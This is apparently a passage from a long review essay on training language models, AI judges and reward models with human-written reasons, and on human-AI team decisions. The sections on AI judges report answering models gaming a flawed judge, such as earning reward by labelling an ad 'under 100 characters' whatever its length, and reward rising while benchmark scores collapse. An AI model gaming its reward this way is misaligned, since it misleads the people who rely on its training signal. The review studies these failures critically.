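Sun and colleagues found that a much larger share of reasons add helpful information in ECQA than in CoS-E, though their figures vary. Their introduction gives 93 percent for ECQA and 12 percent for CoS-E, their abstract gives 88 and 7 percent, and their direct comparison on 120 questions gives 86 and 30 percent.

The researchers then trained T5, a small language model by current standards, with the reasons as part of its input. This is different from training a model to write reasons, and it matters a lot whether the new questions also come with them:

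| Human reasons in training | Accuracy without a reason at test | Accuracy with a human reason at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 46.1 (CoS-E), 55.0 (ECQA) |
| All of CoS-E | 48.2 | 78.5 (CoS-E) |
| All of ECQA | 38.1 | 96.6 (ECQA) |

Much of the accuracy in the last column is due to label leakage, since people who saw only an ECQA reason, without the question, could pick the right answer 78 percent of the time. For a cleaner test, the researchers selected the 59 CoS-E questions whose reasons add knowledge without giving away the answer. Training with 5 percent of the reasons raised accuracy on these questions from 40.7 to 59.9 percent. The paper's headline 47 percent improvement is this gain in relative terms, or about 11 questions.

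Every model trained with reasons did worse than the label-only model when tested without them. The models trained with reasons had learned to depend on them, and new questions normally don't come with reasons.

Sun and colleagues also trained T5 to write its own reasons. Raters found helpful information in these less often than in human reasons, but they were only slightly worse as training material. When the test questions came with human ECQA reasons, accuracy was about 93 percent after training on generated reasons and 97 percent after training on human ones. When the test questions came with generated reasons instead, as they would in everyday use, accuracy stayed below 50 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for label-only training.

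Better language models have narrowed the gap between model-written and human reasons. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) also supplied reasons as input to four BERT-type classifiers. On 840 examples from e-SNLI, human reasons raised average accuracy by 29 points and the best model-written ones by 19. On 750 health claims, model-written reasons did better than those of medical experts. The researchers had told the models writing the reasons not to hint at the label, so part of the human advantage on e-SNLI may come from human reasons that gave the label away.

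### Human and model reasons in prompts

A prompting study gives stronger support for model-written reasons, although it involved no training. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude models whether a job responsibility requires a given skill, such as verbal communication for mentoring. All four annotators initially agreed on only 22 percent of the 973 cases. They discussed the rest, settled on common labels and recorded 314 reasons.

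The table shows F1 scores for prompts with instructions only and for prompts that also contained solved examples with reasons.

| Model | No examples | 10 with human reasons | 10 with model reasons | 50 with human reasons | 50 with model reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
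| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with added thinking | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Model-written reasons scored higher than human ones in every comparison in the study except Claude 3 Haiku with three examples, where human reasons scored 0.49 and model-written ones 0.33. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with ten examples than with none, whichever kind of reason they included.

The comparison was uneven. Itoku and colleagues generated six candidate reasons for each example and used validation data to choose the most effective, but they didn't select among human reasons this way. The published human example is a single sentence about mentoring. The model-written one breaks mentoring into parts, discusses whether it could succeed without speech, and lists what would go wrong. Asking the annotators to follow the same outline would show how much of the difference comes from the outline rather than the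 author.

### Familiar wording

A model trained to write reasons must learn their wording as well as their content, and human wording may be a disadvantage. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written reasoning could work better than training on correct human reasoning, even when the model's reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Paraphrasing the human text to resemble the model's own output also improved results. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model learned mathematics better from its own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. A plausible explanation is that when the notation and level of detail are unfamiliar, a model has to learn a new style as well as a new skill.

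Training on correct reasoning doesn't always work best. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared training on correct reasoning, incorrect reasoning and answers alone, and each worked best on one of three question-answering datasets. Checking every step by hand may therefore improve the reasons without improving the answers.

This weakens the case for paying people to write out reasoning that a model could produce, but has less bearing on reasons that contain information the model lacks. Paraphrasing suggests dividing the work, with people supplying the content and a model putting it into words.

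### FLAME: forty templates from expert input

Li, Shi and Ward (2024), in *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models*, built a system along these lines, called FLAME. They tested it on an Illinois programme that offers people community-based support instead of prison. One task was to predict a client's risk level, which could be moderate, high or very high. It worked in four steps:

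1. GPT-4 turned each client's record into a written profile, including public information about the area where the client lives.
2. The researchers wrote 40 reasons that lead from a profile to a risk level, based on expert input and existing rules for calculating risk scores.
3. A language model used these as patterns to write 3,000 more. The paper calls them synthetic, but they start from real clients' details and recorded risk scores.
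4. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the result and had them assess new clients.

The template scores risk out of ten. For example, a man would get 7 points for unstable work (1), money problems (1), leaving school after ninth grade (2), a heroin problem (2) and living in a high-crime area (1). Being male adds 0.3, for a total of 7.3, which counts as high risk. Relying on public assistance would add another point and make the risk very high. The model may adjust the points to fit the case.

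According to Chicago Booth Review's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines*, FLAME assessed the risk of reoffending with about 75 percent accuracy, compared with 45 to 60 percent for traditional models. FLAME's figure measures how often it matched the official risk level that the programme had recorded for each client, not how well it predicts who will commit another crime.

The gain was largest for very-high-risk clients, where GPT-3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.20 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But the templates drew on established risk formulas and the programme's guide to calculating risk, while the traditional models had to infer those rules from the data. Teaching a model the rules is a sensible use of expert knowledge, but the model also learns any faults in them, such as penalising people for their neighbourhood.

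As controls, Li and colleagues tested prompting, which gave 55 percent accuracy without examples, 60 percent with one and 40 percent with three. The prompted model was apparently GPT-4, so these results and the 75 percent result come from different models as well as different training. The study lacks an important comparison with a language model trained on the same profiles and risk levels but without reasons. That model would also have had the written profiles and area information, which may account for much of the advantage over traditional methods.

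The system also inferred facts that nobody had recorded and passed them to an ordinary classifier. For hospital patients, it estimated how much support each patient would have after leaving, and the classifier then predicted where the patient would go. Adding this estimate raised accuracy from 65.2 to 71.2 percent for logistic regression and from 64.8 to 75.6 percent for a method based on decision trees. This result is more convincing than the one for risk scores, because where a patient went is a fact rather than the output of a formula. But again there was no version trained without reasons for comparison.

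The local information seems to have mattered. When the researchers left out the facts about each client's area, the model was much worse at inferring useful features. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for those facts, since it gave false descriptions of 17 of the 50 zip codes they asked about. For the risk scores, though, the expert knowledge fits into a list of eight rules. Current models follow written instructions far better than GPT-3.5 did, so a new test should also try putting that list in the prompt without training the model.

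## Human reasons in the training of AI judges and reward models

Human reasons can also help train AI judges. A typical judge reads a question and two answers, writes its reasons, and gives a verdict on which answer is better. Developers then use the verdicts to train an answering model by reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, and training makes the winning ones more likely. Most judges learn from human verdicts alone, so training rewards them for picking the answer that people picked, whatever reasons they write.

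### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason can do damage when other models learn from it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a short list of advice, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends practice. The sympathetic answer is better, and a judge that picks it for its bullet points still gets full credit in a test. But when the same judge rewards thousands of new answers, the answering model learns to write bullet points rather than to show sympathy.

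AI judges are prone to reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons because there are only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models almost never reached a correct answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning. In comparisons of two answers, however, 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had flawed reasons, as did 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 percent of those from a small specialised judge.

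"Flawed" here means that the reasons had too little in common with those of human experts. The researchers checked this standard on 49 sets of reasons that they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 45 of the sets correctly when it had the human reasons for comparison, and 36 when it did not. The cheaper GPT-5 mini classified 42 correctly with them and 24 without. Human reasons are therefore useful as a reference for judging other reasons, even for models that could write plausible reasons themselves.

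The percentages depend heavily on the test used, though. Lai and colleagues applied a different test to comparisons from the same dataset, HelpSteer3, and found wrong reasons behind only 12 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, a share they call "spurious correctness".

They also used two judges with nearly equal accuracy to train copies of the same answering model. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict 74.1 percent of the time and RRM-32B 74.7 percent, and they were just as close on two other tests. But spurious correctness was 40 percent for Qwen3-14B and 59 percent for RRM-32B. The answering model's reward kept rising in both training runs, but its scores on independent benchmarks improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. Because the judges also differ in other ways, this comparison alone can't show that their reasons made the difference. It does show that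 a judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model trained on its verdicts will perform.

### Counting the experts' points

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how many of the human experts' reasons an AI judge also finds. The reasons come from HelpSteer3, in which experts compared pairs of answers to general, science, coding and multilingual questions and explained their choices in free text. GPT-5 split these explanations into single points, each naming a specific fault in one of the answers. It dropped vague remarks such as "perfectly helpful", merged duplicates and left out points on which the experts contradicted each other. The resulting test has 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each.

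The scoring has four steps:

1. The judge lists its reasons, most important first, and gives a verdict.
2. Another language model scores how fully the judge's reasons cover each human point, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
3. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, so a single broad remark can't match several of them.
4. The total, divided by the number of human points, is the score for that comparison.

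The average over all comparisons is the judge's *rationale consistency*. When testing judges, the researchers also limit each one to the same number of reasons, such as five.

One comparison concerns a request for powerful ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a limit of 100, which the experts read as 100 characters. Answer A has four slogans with hashtags. Answer B has three slogans, labeled in a heading as fewer than 100 characters. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, chose B.

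| Experts' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Rationale consistency | 0% | 75% |

The reasons o3-mini gave were that B states the character limit, uses emoji and labels each option. It relied on the heading without checking the length of the ads. A's first slogan is about 120 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them, so a judge has to count to find the fault. An answering model that learned from o3-mini's reasons could earn reward by writing "under 100 characters" above an ad of any length. The experts' last point counts against the answer they preferred. A judge that only looks for support for its verdict would leave that point out.

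The best of 19 language models had a rationale consistency of about 40 percent. o3-mini scored almost half as high as o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The scores barely changed when a different language model did the matching, and the models' ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons from other annotators.

A score of 40 percent is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many of these points a second group of experts would have found. People often disagree about evidence, so the second group might also score well below 100 percent. The measure is better for comparing judges than for deciding whether one of them reasons well enough.

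The paper uses "deceptive alignment" to describe correct verdicts given for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The experiments don't test for that intent, and o3-mini's reasons look careless rather than deceptive.

### Rewarding the reasons and the verdict

To train a judge, the researchers multiply two scores:

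reward = reason score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict matches the human one and 0 otherwise. The reason score also takes the order of the reasons into account:

reason score = (1/H) · Σ_k m_k · P_k

H is the number of human points. m_k is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human point and 0 if it doesn't. P_k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human point.

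In the advertising example, o3 gave three matching reasons for four human points, so its reason score is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Two vague remarks at the top of its list would lower this to (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 ≈ 0.36. The same remarks at the end would not change the score, so a judge can add guesses there without lowering its score. The researchers set no limit on the number of reasons during training, but the fixed limit in the later test keeps such guesses from inflating the reported consistency.

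Other researchers combine the scores differently. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if both the verdict and the central reason are right. Wang and colleagues give 1 for a right verdict and a bonus of λ for good reasons. Assuming that both methods would accept o3's reasons, the rewards would be:

| Judge's output | Verdict only | Product | Lai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
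| Right verdict with o3's reasons | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Right verdict with o3-mini's reasons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product scores a right verdict with no matching reasons as a complete failure, which is harsh if the judge noticed a real fault that the experts overlooked. The bonus is more lenient, but it still gives o3-mini most of the reward.

All of these methods let the judge make the experts' points in its own words, so it doesn't have to learn an unfamiliar style.

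Scoring the judge's reasons can also help it learn from comparisons it already gets right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* trains the judge by having it try each comparison eight times and favouring the attempts that earn more than the group's average. If all eight verdicts are right, a reward based only on verdicts is the same for every attempt, so the judge learns nothing from that comparison. Adding the reason score can still give careful attempts a higher reward than lucky ones.

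The researchers trained two judges with each kind of reward. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle differences rather than style, and JudgeBench has difficult problems in reasoning, knowledge, maths and code.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons and verdict | 86.7 | 79.1 |
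| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons and verdict | 87.1 | 82.0 |

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* summarises the gains as 3 and 7 points, but its detailed results show gains of 2.2 and 6.3 points for the larger judge and 3.1 and 9.1 for the smaller one. The larger judge's score on JudgeBench rose from 76.2 to 95.2 for code and from 65.6 to 73.4 for knowledge, but its maths score didn't change. These gains are large compared with most from highlights or explanation losses.

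Rationale consistency changed as follows:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24% |
| Verdict only | 21% | 17% |
| Reasons and verdict | 37% | 25% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse than they were before. The combined reward raised consistency well above its starting level on HelpSteer3, but did little more than prevent the decline on creative writing, which was not in the training data.

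Before training, 18 percent of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. After verdict-only training, 62 percent did. With the combined reward, almost none did, partly because GPT-5 was told to keep only faults when it split the experts' explanations, so praise had little chance of matching a human point.

The researchers also tried rewarding the judge for its reasons alone. It then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons, so the verdict score is necessary too.

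Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a judge with 7 billion parameters. The bonus for reasons raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 percent, a gain of 1.8 points. Giving the bonus even for wrong verdicts lowered the average to 62.8 percent. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8 percent with the bonus, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but that figure leaves out one of the seven benchmarks.

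### Do better reasons train better models?

The more important test of a judge is how well a model answers after being trained with it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Training with the verdict-only judge raised the model's creative writing score from 41.1 to 62.0 percent, and training with the combined judge raised it to 69.1 percent. On the other requests, the model scored 19.1 percent with the verdict-only judge and 21.2 percent with the combined judge, a difference within the margins of error. The paper suggests that creative requests contain many small requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge doesn't check.

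Lai and colleagues used six versions of two judges to train the same answering model. Before training, the model averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks. The table shows each judge's results on HelpSteer3 and the answering model's average score after training.

| Judge | Training of the judge | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness | Answering model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
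| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasons and verdict | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons and verdict | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

Compared with verdict-only training, rewarding the reasons changed the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 by only 0.2 and 0.8 points, but it raised the answering model's score by more than two points in both cases. Most of this benefit would not have shown up in a test of verdict accuracy alone.

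The researchers added RRM-32B and calculated how well each measure predicts the answering model's score. The share of comparisons with both a right verdict and a right reason correlated with that score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the dataset, while verdict accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. These figures are imprecise because there were only seven judges, one of which did very badly. The judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 were also within four points of each other, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

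Most of the answering model's improvement was on conversation benchmarks scored by AI judges. On the AIME 2025 maths problems, its score fell slightly after training, from 67.6 to 67.2 percent, even with the best judge. AI judges may share preferences that people don't have, so having people compare the answers would give stronger evidence, though Wang and colleagues did use four AI judges from different companies. The model trained with the help of human reasons won 52 percent of the comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39 percent. Its answers were also shorter, so it didn't win by writing more.

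### When most verdicts have no reasons

Few datasets of human verdicts include reasons. Wang and colleagues first rewarded the judge's reasons where human reasons existed and only its verdicts elsewhere. This worked worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout. They attribute this to conflict between the two kinds of reward. To solve this, they trained a second model to predict how well the judge's reasons would match human ones, and used its predictions for the comparisons without human reasons. The second model needed regular updates during training because its predictions became less accurate as the judge changed.

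Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a more detailed substitute. One helper model learns from human reasons to write a checklist for any comparison. Another marks each item on the list as covered, missing or wrong in the judge's reasons. With c covered, u missing and w wrong items, the reason score is

2c / (2c + u + 2w)

In the advertising example, o3's reasons cover three points and miss one, so they score 6/7, or 0.86. If o3 had made a false claim about the fourth point instead of omitting it, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75. If the judge reaches the wrong verdict on every attempt at a comparison, it also receives the checklist with its mistakes marked and tries again.

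They had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human reasons from HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human reasons | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Combined reward of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
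| Method of Wang and colleagues | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The combined reward did not beat verdict-only training here. This may not contradict the earlier gains, because the combined reward can only use comparisons with human reasons and so had a fifth of the data. The result could also mean that 12,000 comparisons with reasons are worth about as much as 60,000 without. Checking this would require a verdict-only judge trained on the same 12,000 comparisons, which the paper doesn't include.

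Directly imitating the human reasons made the smaller judge worse than it was before training. On other tasks, models also often got worse when they learned to write reasons.

EnGRICH gained about three points over verdict-only training. When Li and colleagues used the checklists only for the 12,000 comparisons with human reasons, Gemma's average fell to 67.4, the same as with verdicts alone. The gain therefore depended on extending the experts' standards to comparisons that no expert had explained. The human reasons also contributed, since accuracy rose as the researchers increased their number from none to 12,000. A much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted the human reasons into the first checklists, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge.

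### Reasons that no expert wrote

If a helper model can write the checklist, people may not need to supply reasons. Much of the evidence from Lai and colleagues comes from model-written reasons. Gemini 3 Pro combined the experts' comments for HelpSteer3, but for the rest of the training data it received only the correct verdict and had to explain it. The results show that rewarding reasons can help, but not that people have to write them.

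However, model-written reasons make the evaluation harder to trust. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the judges on the test data, and its own spurious correctness was the lowest of all the models, at 1.6 percent on one dataset where only 63 percent of its verdicts were right. It had written the reference reasons for that dataset, so the low figure is little evidence that a person would accept its reasons. Its grading agreed well with human grading on 53 HelpSteer3 cases, but those cases had human comments.

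Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct the thinking behind existing human ratings of stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. A reasoning model rated each text up to 16 times, writing out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human rating. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to produce both the reasoning and the rating.

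They measured agreement with people using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Training | Average τ over eight tasks | Complexity of stories | Engagement of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.275 |
| Ratings only | 0.191 | 0.329 | 0.166 |
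| Ratings and inferred thoughts | 0.281 | 0.463 | 0.048 |

Ignoring ties, the average improvement from 0.197 to 0.281 means that the model ordered about 64 percent of pairs as people did, up from 60 percent. Training on ratings alone brought no average gain. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers trained a separate model for each task with the inferred thoughts but a single model for all tasks with the ratings.

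The filter is also weaker than it seems. On a five-point scale, a model that guessed at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts for 97 percent of the texts, since 1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97. Some of the kept thoughts probably lead to the right rating for the wrong reasons. This may partly explain why the model got worse at rating how engaging a story is, a task where the reader's reaction is hard to derive from the text. The researchers suspect the cause was a shortage of good data for that task.

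The inferred thoughts were also useful without any training. A language model summarised them into clearer rating instructions, with a procedure to follow and concrete descriptions of each grade. The average τ of four commercial models was 0.316 with the original instructions and 0.361 with the new ones, which was higher than that of the small trained model.

### Judges that learn from verdicts alone

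In some areas, judges without reasons do better. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of short stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the one with more upvotes as the better story. They trained judges on about 44,000 pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones. Judges that gave only a verdict agreed with readers 78 percent of the time. When the researchers trained judges to write a reason first, using reasons from GPT-4.1, accuracy fell to 72 percent, although larger judges trained this way reached 74 percent.

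GPT-4.1 agreed with readers on only 70 percent of the test pairs. Its reasons may not describe what readers liked, and a judge that imitates them would then learn the wrong standard. Upvotes also come without explanations, so nobody could check the model's reasons against the readers' own. The result is good evidence against using a model's reasons to teach literary taste, but the experiment didn't test human reasons. Li and colleagues found that checklists from human reasons raised accuracy on LitBench by 2 to 3 points over verdict-only training, though both of their judges remained well below 78 percent.

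High agreement with Reddit's upvotes also carried over poorly to other writing. Fein and colleagues had one of their verdict-only judges choose the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. People preferred its best story to its worst only 56 percent of the time. On other writing benchmarks, the judge's accuracy ranged from 47 to 67 percent, where guessing would score 50. The researchers didn't run these tests on the judges that wrote reasons, so it is unknown whether reasons would have helped.

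Expert ratings without reasons also worked well for philosophical arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. The model outputs only a digit from 0 to 9, without writing reasons. Training rewards it for putting most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating, so a near miss lowers the reward only slightly.

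Training this way on a few hundred rated critiques closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On one split of the data, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 after longer training on fewer critiques. The share of the worst model-written critiques that the model scored at least 0.9 out of 1 fell from 29 percent to zero. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised their phrasing.

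A rating on a ten-point scale is harder to guess than a choice between two answers, which may be one reason the model learned so much from the ratings. The researchers chose this design partly because their experts had written few comments and because writing full reasoning takes much longer than rating a critique. They didn't train a comparison version with human reasons. They also haven't used the judge to train another model, which they expect could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

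## Whether people decide better with a rationale-trained model

Many of the models described so far would advise a person rather than decide alone. For example, a specialist checks the software's cancer codes, and a doctor makes the diagnosis. The relevant measure is then team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the model's advice. Team accuracy depends on how accurate the person and the model are, and on the person's reliance, which is how often they adopt advice that contradicts their own judgement. More reliance improves team accuracy only if the person adopts good advice more often than bad.

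In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) judge a team of a person and a model by whether it is more accurate than either alone, a standard they call complementary performance. If it isn't, letting the more accurate of the two decide would give at least as many right answers, though there may be legal or ethical reasons for the person to decide anyway.

### A more accurate model can be the worse partner

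In an invented example, a person judges 100 cases and gets 30 wrong. Model A, trained on labels alone, gets 20 wrong, including 6 that the person also gets wrong. Model B, trained on labels and human reasons, gets 16 wrong, but the person also gets 12 of those wrong.

| | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 66 |
| Only the model right | 24 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 4 |
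| Both wrong | 6 | 12 |
| Model's accuracy alone | 80 | 84 |
| Best possible team accuracy | 94 | 88 |

A person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would reach 94 with model A and 88 with model B. On yes-or-no questions, the person and the model give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so no disagreement prompts the person to look again.

Real people don't always choose correctly. If they keep every answer on which they agree with the model, then

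team accuracy = both right + a · (only the model right) + r · (only the person right)

where a is the share of good advice that the person adopts and r is the share of bad advice that they reject. Someone who always follows the model has a = 1 and r = 0, which gives 80 with model A and 84 with model B. Someone who resolves three quarters of the disagreements correctly, whichever side is right, gets 84.5 with A and 82.5 with B. The two models are equally good partners when a and r are both 62.5 percent. So model A is the better partner only for a person who is reasonably good at telling good advice from bad.

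The problem with model B is that its errors overlap with the person's. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 5, and the best possible team accuracy would be 95%.

Training on human rationales may lead a model to make some of the same mistakes as the person using it, because annotators can only mark evidence they notice, and a model that imitates them may miss the same things. It can also correct mistakes that the person would have caught anyway. For example, training a model to stop relying on a coloured square in the corner of a picture raises the model's accuracy a lot, but raises the accuracy of the person and model together by less, because the person would have spotted many of the mistakes the square caused.

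### A direct test with synthetic faces

A direct test of whether training on human rationales helps the human-AI team must compare the decisions people make with advice from a rationale-trained model and from a label-only model. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley et al., 2022) made this comparison using the CYBORG detectors, some of which had learned from human saliency maps.

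In one study, 1,260 crowd workers judged 18 faces alone and then another 18 with help from a detector. Each set had six real faces and two fakes from each of six generators. Workers saw the detector's decision, a heat map of the regions behind it, or both. The detector was either label-only or human-guided, and each of the six combinations had about 210 people.

Without help, people recognised 66 percent of real faces and 52 percent of synthetic ones, about 56 percent overall. Heat maps did not change overall accuracy, whether shown with or without the detector's decision. Showing people only the decision raised accuracy to about 59 percent, and to 61 percent when it came from the human-guided detector.

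To test how much the adviser's accuracy mattered, the researchers also simulated two AIs by generating labels that were right 10 percent of the time for one and 90 percent for the other. This table compares all four advisers on the same subset of images.

| Adviser | Adviser's accuracy | Accuracy of the people it advised |
|---|---|---|
| Invented AI | 10% | 56.6% |
| Label-only detector | 50% | 57.5% |
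| Human-guided detector | 60% | 60.4% |
| Invented AI | 90% | 63.2% |

Boyd and colleagues conclude that human-guided models support people better. But the human-guided detector was also more accurate, which alone could explain the gain. Ruling this out would require comparing it with an equally accurate detector trained only on labels.

The gain may also be smaller than reported. The paper gives separate accuracies for real and synthetic faces, and since there were twice as many synthetic faces, the weighted average of the two should equal the total accuracy. It does, almost exactly, for the two invented AIs and in four other conditions of the experiment, but not for the two real detectors. There, the separate figures imply 58.8 percent with the label-only detector and 59.1 percent with the human-guided one, a difference of 0.3 points instead of 2.9. I would not rely much on either difference.

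None of these people did well. Calling every face synthetic would have scored 67 percent, although the participants had no way of knowing that. When the adviser was 90 percent accurate, they rejected so much good advice that they scored 27 points below it. Telling them how accurate it was raised their accuracy slightly, to 65 percent. For this task, getting people to use good advice would have improved their accuracy far more than switching from one detector to the other.

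The heat maps are a fair test of whether plausible explanations help people, because those from the human-guided detector were much closer to the regions people marked, with a mean squared difference of about 0.13 compared with 0.24. They helped no more than the other maps. When people saw a detector's map alongside its decision, they agreed with the detector more often but were less accurate than when they saw the decision alone. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of such maps, similarly notes that they often increased people's trust without improving their work with the AI.

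In the experiment, people correctly identified only about a quarter of the faces from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN2-ADA, and judged them real more often than they did actual real faces. A detector meant to help people would need to be strongest on these faces. But CYBORG learned only from faces that annotators had judged correctly, so it had no saliency maps for the faces that fooled them. The human-guided detector might therefore share people's weakness, but the overall averages can't show whether it did.

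### Choosing examples that look similar to people

A related experiment had much larger effects, although it used human judgements of similarity instead of reasons. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied models that help people decide by showing them past cases. For a new chest X-ray, the model picks the most similar healthy X-ray and the most similar one with pneumonia from its training data. The person sees both, but not the model's own prediction, and decides which one the new X-ray resembles more.

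This only works if the model and the person mean the same thing by "similar". A model trained on labels may treat two pictures as neighbours because of details that people can't see. The researchers therefore asked crowd workers which of two pictures looked more like a third, and added a term to the training loss:

½ · label loss + ½ · max( d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0 )

Here d is the distance between two pictures in the model's internal representation. If the chosen picture is at distance 2 and the rejected one at 2.5, the maximum in the second term is 0.5, and training widens the gap between the two distances. The term is zero once the rejected picture is at least one unit further away than the chosen one.

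The table shows how often people without specialist training decided correctly.

| How the examples were chosen | Butterfly or moth | Healthy or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| At random within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| By the label-only model | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| By the model with similarity judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The 35-point gain on butterflies is partly due to the label-only model's examples being worse than random ones. Compared with random examples, the gains are 18 and 13 points, still far larger than any in the face experiment.

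A simulation suggests that the information about human perception was responsible for the improvement. Liu and colleagues trained models on pictures of fictional insects and tested them on a simulated user. The user was right 89.7 percent of the time with label-only training and 94.9 percent of the time with similarity judgements. When the researchers instead derived the comparisons from the labels, by assuming that insects of the same kind are always more similar, accuracy fell to 72.3 percent. When they kept only judgements between two insects of the same kind, which can't reveal the label, accuracy was 96.0 percent.

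These teams still weren't complementary. The label-only models classified over 97 percent of the real pictures correctly on their own, so the best way to use them would have been to take their predictions. The experiment is more relevant where a person has to make the decision or where people need to learn the task.

It also suggests a distinction missing from the argument about shared errors. A model can present evidence the way people do without making the same mistakes. Presenting evidence this way helps communication, but if the model also made people's mistakes, they would have no reason to work with it.

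### Dermatologists with and without explanations

The remaining evidence is indirect, because it doesn't compare the decisions people make with help from a rationale-trained model to those they make with help from a label-only one. In one of the closest studies, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 14 dermatologists explain the diagnosis for 3,611 images of skin lesions by naming features, such as grey patterns, and marking where they were. They trained a classifier to detect these features and to diagnose melanoma if it found at least two that indicate melanoma. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81 percent, compared with 80 percent for a label-only classifier.

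The researchers then tested 116 clinicians in three phases:

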